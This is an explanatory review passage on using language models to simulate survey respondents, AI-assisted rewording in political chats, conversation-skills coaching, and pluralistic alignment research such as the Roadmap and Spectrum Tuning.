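Psychologists often measure a trait with a set of related questions and check whether each person's answers are consistent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, applied such checks to simulated versions of a 68-question survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They combined five checks into a score from 0 to 1. The best of 47 text-generating models scored 0.813. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that copies the answer frequencies and correlations in human data and uses no language model, scored 0.824 when they fitted it to other employees' answers.

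The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the problem isn't limited to older models. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly higher in none. However, a second sample of 100 real employees scored below the best models, so the score can't distinguish good simulations from people at this sample size.

Another of their results matters more for the backstory method. They gave the models eleven facts about each employee, such as age, education and position. A conventional regression using the same facts predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than using the other employees' answer frequencies. No model could have learned much about these people from such a profile. The BYU group's vote study had an easier task, because party predicts an American's vote far better than job title predicts how someone feels at work.

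Fine-tuning on complete questionnaires can make simulated answers more coherent. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, trained one model to predict how often people choose each answer and another to predict which answers occur in the same person. They reweighted the second model's questionnaires to match the first model's frequencies and checked the result with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions. On unseen questions from a European survey, the average error in alpha was 0.078, compared with 0.363 for a model trained on one question at a time and 0.507 for a model with no such training. The method still worked with 1,000 training respondents. Because it needs their answers, it can extend human data but not replace it.

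### What the newest studies support

Suchecki and Florès suggest why silicon samples do well on averages and badly on individuals. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey and compared the two groups' answers to 15 attitude questions. The facts in the persona accounted for 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, compared with 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. The models were giving something close to the typical answer for each kind of person. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated human average for a profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Asking the models again didn't help much, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the persona left unexplained.

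They conclude that simulated respondents can help pretest questionnaires, explore the likely direction of a result and compare broad groups, but advise against using them as copies of individuals or to study differences within a group. Both of their models were small or inexpensive, but the Lithuanian results give little reason to expect that newer releases would fix the problem.

Experiments are a promising use for simulation because researchers often care most about an average effect. Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses to 476 experimental treatments, and Miller reports a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. This was about as accurate as predictions by human experts, and the model did equally well on studies published after its training. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend simulations for pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities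 can matter more than avoiding false positives. Jessica, a contributor to the Statistical Modeling blog, agrees about piloting but doubts that simulations can establish new facts about people. A researcher has to collect human answers to a new question before knowing whether a simulation is right about it.

If those answers are needed anyway, researchers can combine them with simulated ones. David Broska, a sociology graduate student at Stanford, proposes doing this with prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

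estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

The first average covers everyone the model simulates, and the second covers a smaller random sample who also answered for themselves. Suppose 60% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Among 500 of them who also took the real survey, the model predicted 58% support, but only 51% actually supported it. The model overestimated support by 7 points in that sample, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 7 = 53%. If the model's errors differ a lot from person to person, the correction is imprecise and the simulated answers add little to the 500 real ones.

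## AI help in difficult conversations, and whose values a model should reflect

The BYU group also used GPT-3 to help real people talk to each other. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could make arguments about gun control more respectful without changing anyone's mind about guns.

### Rewording an argument about guns

In October 2022, 1,574 Americans took part in the experiment. The researchers paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict, and each pair discussed the subject in an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, one person got help from GPT-3.

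The program first offered help on that person's first message of more than four words, and then at every other turn after that, whatever the message's tone. Before the message was sent, the program suggested three rewordings. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit the message or keep the original. In an example from Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023), someone types "You are incredibly naive" but instead sends a message beginning "I understand that you value guns".

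Argyle and colleagues report that people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. Polite versions made up 40% of the accepted suggestions, and the other two kinds made up 30% each. However, their analysis of the wording covers "all 899" messages that a suggestion replaced. This is exactly half of 1,798, so the true acceptance rate is unclear.

After the chat, participants rated how heard and understood they felt, and answered questions about democratic reciprocity, meaning willingness to respect and listen to opponents on gun policy in general. When the chat included at least one round of suggestions, partners of people who had the assistant rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on reciprocity. In chats with four or more rounds, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people who had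 the assistant didn't rate the conversation any better, perhaps because the suggestions aimed to make the other person feel heard, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

Only 44% of participants were in chats that reached the planned length. The researchers compared them with people in ordinary chats of the same length, which is fair if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed. But people who stay for a long argument with a stranger may differ from people who leave, so the 6-point figure doesn't show that more suggestions would help everyone more. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

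Views on gun policy shifted slightly in all the chats, and no more with the assistant than without it. The Decoder quotes Rytting as saying that the suggestions had significant effects in "decreasing divisiveness and increasing conversation quality" while leaving policy views unchanged. In BYU News' *AI-powered chat assistance elevates online conversation quality, BYU study finds*, Wingate considers persuasive AI dangerous and contrasts it with this kind of help. The contrast isn't complete, because the assistant did change respect for opponents, which is also an attitude. The researchers chose an attitude that they thought democracy needs.

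The published paper credits Rytting with helping to design and carry out the research, analyze the data and write the text. All eight authors claim equal contributions. Vin Howe, then an undergraduate, built the chat platform.

The researchers paid the participants, who were anonymous to each other and discussed a single topic, so an argument between relatives might go differently. This kind of assistant also helps only while it is running. The BYU group, without Rytting, has since tried to teach people the skill itself, and listed a paper, "Productive Disagreement as a Skill", for a 2026 political science conference. According to BYU SAIL's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills*, one AI program in this project coaches people in political discussion and another gives them a heated argument to practice on. The lab claims in its summary that practice can build confidence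 and reduce conflict, but gives no figures.

### Practicing with a simulated partner

Lin and colleagues, with Rytting as third of six authors, tested similar training for personal conversations in 2024. Their program, IMBUE, teaches DEAR MAN, a method from dialectical behavior therapy. The method consists of five conversational strategies (describe, express, assert, reinforce and negotiate) and two states of mind (mindful and confident). People usually learn DEAR MAN from a therapist and practice at home with paper worksheets.

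In IMBUE, GPT-4 plays the other person, such as a boss whose employee wants a raise, and is told to be hard to convince. The full version also suggests a skill before each message, rates what the user writes and proposes improvements. To make this feedback resemble a clinician's, the researchers had six experts annotate 18 practice conversations. For each new message, the program finds similar ones among these and adds them to the prompt, pairing weak messages with the experts' rewrites. Doctoral students in computer science judged 83% of IMBUE's suggestions to be similar to the experts', compared with 51% without the pairs and 6% for GPT-4 with none of these additions.

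In the trial, 86 people each described two difficult situations from their own lives and practiced the easier one. Everyone had a simulated partner and the standard worksheet, and the researchers randomly chose who would also get feedback. The table shows the change after one session.

| | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | +0.1% | +17.6% |
| Confidence | +16.9% | +43.6% |
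| Worry | −26.9% | −30.9% |
| Fear | −25.1% | −40.8% |
| Sadness | −17.3% | −29.9% |

The improvement in skill carried over to the harder situation, which participants hadn't practiced, but the improvements in confidence and emotions were not statistically significant there.

The skill result is weaker than it looks because the model that gave the feedback also scored the participants, who may partly have learned what earns a high score from that model. People in the feedback group also revised their messages, so they got more practice. Since nobody received the worksheet alone, the trial can't show how much the simulated partner helped by itself. The researchers didn't follow participants into the real conversations or check whether the simulated boss behaved like the real one.

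A program that coaches people also needs some idea of what a good conversation is. IMBUE counts winning a negotiation but getting agitated as a poor result. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one culture may see confidence where another sees aggression, and leave that problem to later research.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The Roadmap, which Rytting co-wrote in the same month, deals with this problem in general terms. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could serve people who disagree. One of the survey questions they used shows how much the three differ. It asks whether getting a divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

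A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers. In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. If asked about divorce, the model might explain that many people accept it, that others believe marriage vows are binding, and that others think divorce is a private matter and not a moral one.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a perspective the user chooses. The same model should be able to explain why a conservative Catholic might condemn divorce and why a secular liberal might not.

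With distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does:

P(answer | question, model) = P(answer | question, population)

If 60% of a country's people find divorce acceptable, 25% find it unacceptable and 15% say it isn't a moral issue, the model should give those answers in the same proportions.

A silicon sample needs both steerable and distributional pluralism, because each backstory steers the model and the combined answers should match the population. But a distributional model would be a strange adviser, because a quarter of the people who asked it about divorce would hear that divorce is wrong, and might hear nothing else. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism and that the right choice depends on the use.

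### Measuring pluralism

They also propose three kinds of benchmark, or standard test. A multi-objective benchmark reports separate scores for goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model clearly beats another only if it scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether users can make one model weigh those goals differently. A children's tutor might need 80% of the weight on harmlessness, while a tool for crime novelists might need much less. The benchmark steers the model toward each weighting in turn, scores it by that weighting and adds up the results.

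A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen group would rate an answer, then combines the ratings by an explicit rule. Suppose three jurors give answer A ratings of 9, 9 and 1, and answer B ratings of 5, 6 and 5. A has the higher average, at 6.3 to 5.3. If the rule is to please the least satisfied juror as much as possible, B wins by 5 to 1. One family of rules covers both:

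w = ( (1/n) · Σ jᵢ^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here jᵢ is juror i's rating and n is the number of jurors. When α is 0, w is the average, and as α grows, the lowest ratings count for more. At α = 1, w is the geometric mean, which already favors B by 5.3 to 4.3. Ordinary post-training also combines people's preferences, but developers don't have to state the rule.

### Before and after post-training

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. To test this, they compared models' answers with human answers to 741 international survey questions and 120 personality questions. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The table gives the distance before post-training and, after the slash, after it. (LLaMA appears twice because they tested two post-trained versions, Alpaca and Tulu.)

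| Model | Americans | Japanese | Personality questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca version | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| LLaMA, Tulu version | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.48 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.57 | 0.37 / 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 / 0.52 | 0.33 / 0.51 | 0.29 / 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.44 |

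Post-training moved the models further from people in every case except GPT-3 on the personality questions. The researchers advise caution about GPT-3 because they couldn't confirm that its two versions were the same model before and after post-training.

Much of the gap comes from how widely the models spread their answers. The Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. Before post-training, the models' answers were more varied than the Americans', with average entropies between 1.19 and 1.40. After post-training, the answers of every model except Alpaca were less varied than the Americans', at 0.51 to 0.81.

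The researchers then shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options, which kept the spread the same but removed any information about which answers are popular. This moved every model further from the Americans, so the original probabilities contained some information about American opinion. But in four of the six pairs, the shuffled model from before post-training was still closer to the Americans than the unshuffled model from after it. A model can evidently score much better on this measure by spreading its answers out, even over the wrong options. The results are good evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the earlier versions hold more accurate information about populations.

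### Who decides what is reasonable?

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They also allow further restrictions for safety. They suggest that a developer could survey people, group similar answers and keep those with enough support.

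That makes the decision visible, but the developer still has to make it. A view held by 7% of people counts as reasonable with a threshold of 5% but not with one of 10%. The developer also has to choose whom to survey. Polling can create false balance too, by putting a fringe opinion next to a well-supported one. The researchers propose that the model state how much support each answer has, but they concede that models were bad at this.

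The other definitions have similar problems. Steering a model toward a broad group can produce a stereotype, and someone has to rule out perspectives such as hate speech. A model that matches a population will repeat that population's harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, unless developers filter them by some standard of reasonableness. It is also hard to say which population a chatbot with users worldwide should match.

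Some philosophers hold that certain values, such as liberty and equality, can't be traded against each other on a common scale. Sorensen and colleagues admit that their trade-off benchmarks are incompatible with this view, but add that most of machine learning is too. They reply more generally that they want developers to state whose values a model should follow so that others can dispute the choice, and that they aren't trying to settle the question themselves. This is a reasonable defense of their definitions, but it leaves the political choice of whose values to follow to whoever trains the model.

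### From the Roadmap to Spectrum Tuning

The Roadmap became the basis of Sorensen's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, whose acknowledgments thank Rytting for mentoring Sorensen in research at BYU. One chapter, which bears directly on simulated respondents, introduces value profiles, short descriptions of a person's values that a model infers from that person's past judgments. The profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those judgments and predicted new judgments better than demographic facts did. A backstory might therefore work better if it described what someone values as well as their age and race.

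In another chapter, *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) try to repair the damage from post-training. They first measured it on more than 90 tasks, many of which involve predicting one person's answers from that person's earlier answers. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. It did little harm on ordinary tests of ability and often helped, so the problem was specific to adapting to new information about a person or a distribution.

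Spectrum Tuning starts from a model that has had no post-training. Each training example contains a task description followed by several answers, in random order, from the same source, such as one person's survey responses or numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has only the description when predicting the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers. It can then use the earlier answers to narrow its prediction of each later one.

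The researchers tried this on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, each model had 100 attempts at tasks with many correct answers, such as naming a car model or a prime number. Given only a description of the task, models trained with the new method gave an average of 36.7 different correct answers. Models with conventional post-training gave 11.7 because they kept repeating answers, and the original models gave 5.8 because they often misunderstood the task.

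Spectrum Tuning matched human and random distributions in unfamiliar datasets better than the original models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Its average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the original models and 0.228 after conventional post-training. This divergence is the square of the distance in the Roadmap, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. The new models improve on the original ones mostly by following a description without losing their variety. They still do worse than conventional assistants on tests with one correct answer, and they often ignored instructions such as "In five words". The researchers think that giving the best single answer and representing a range of people may conflict so much that each job will need a different model.

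Other researchers have found that models' output lacks diversity. Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies that link this loss of diversity to alignment, including Murthy and colleagues' work on conceptual diversity. The loss could reduce creativity and make minority perspectives disappear, and a reader who sees only one fluent answer can't tell what is missing.

### Rytting's own views

On his undated homepage, Rytting writes that the interest he probably cares about most is using language models to help people think, feel and decide more deliberately. His examples include whether to quit a job and whether to stay in a hard relationship. He is sure that models can help with such decisions, but he doesn't know whether they should.

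He would also like to run randomized trials on simulated people and to simulate populations that researchers can't reach. He finds this much more exciting than making existing research cheaper. But simulations of people nobody can reach are harder to verify, because researchers have no human answers to check them against.

On the page, Rytting writes that social scientists hardly use language models, which is no longer true. He also writes that models can't review research literature well or reliably, but he was judging the models of the time. He thought it might help to keep a model's knowledge in a searchable index that people could update, separate from the model's weights.

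His questions about alignment have lasted better: "To whom are we aligning? At what point in time?" The Roadmap discusses the choice of people much more than the choice of date. If developers match a model to a country's views on divorce in one year and those views change, the model will keep giving the old answers until someone runs the survey again.
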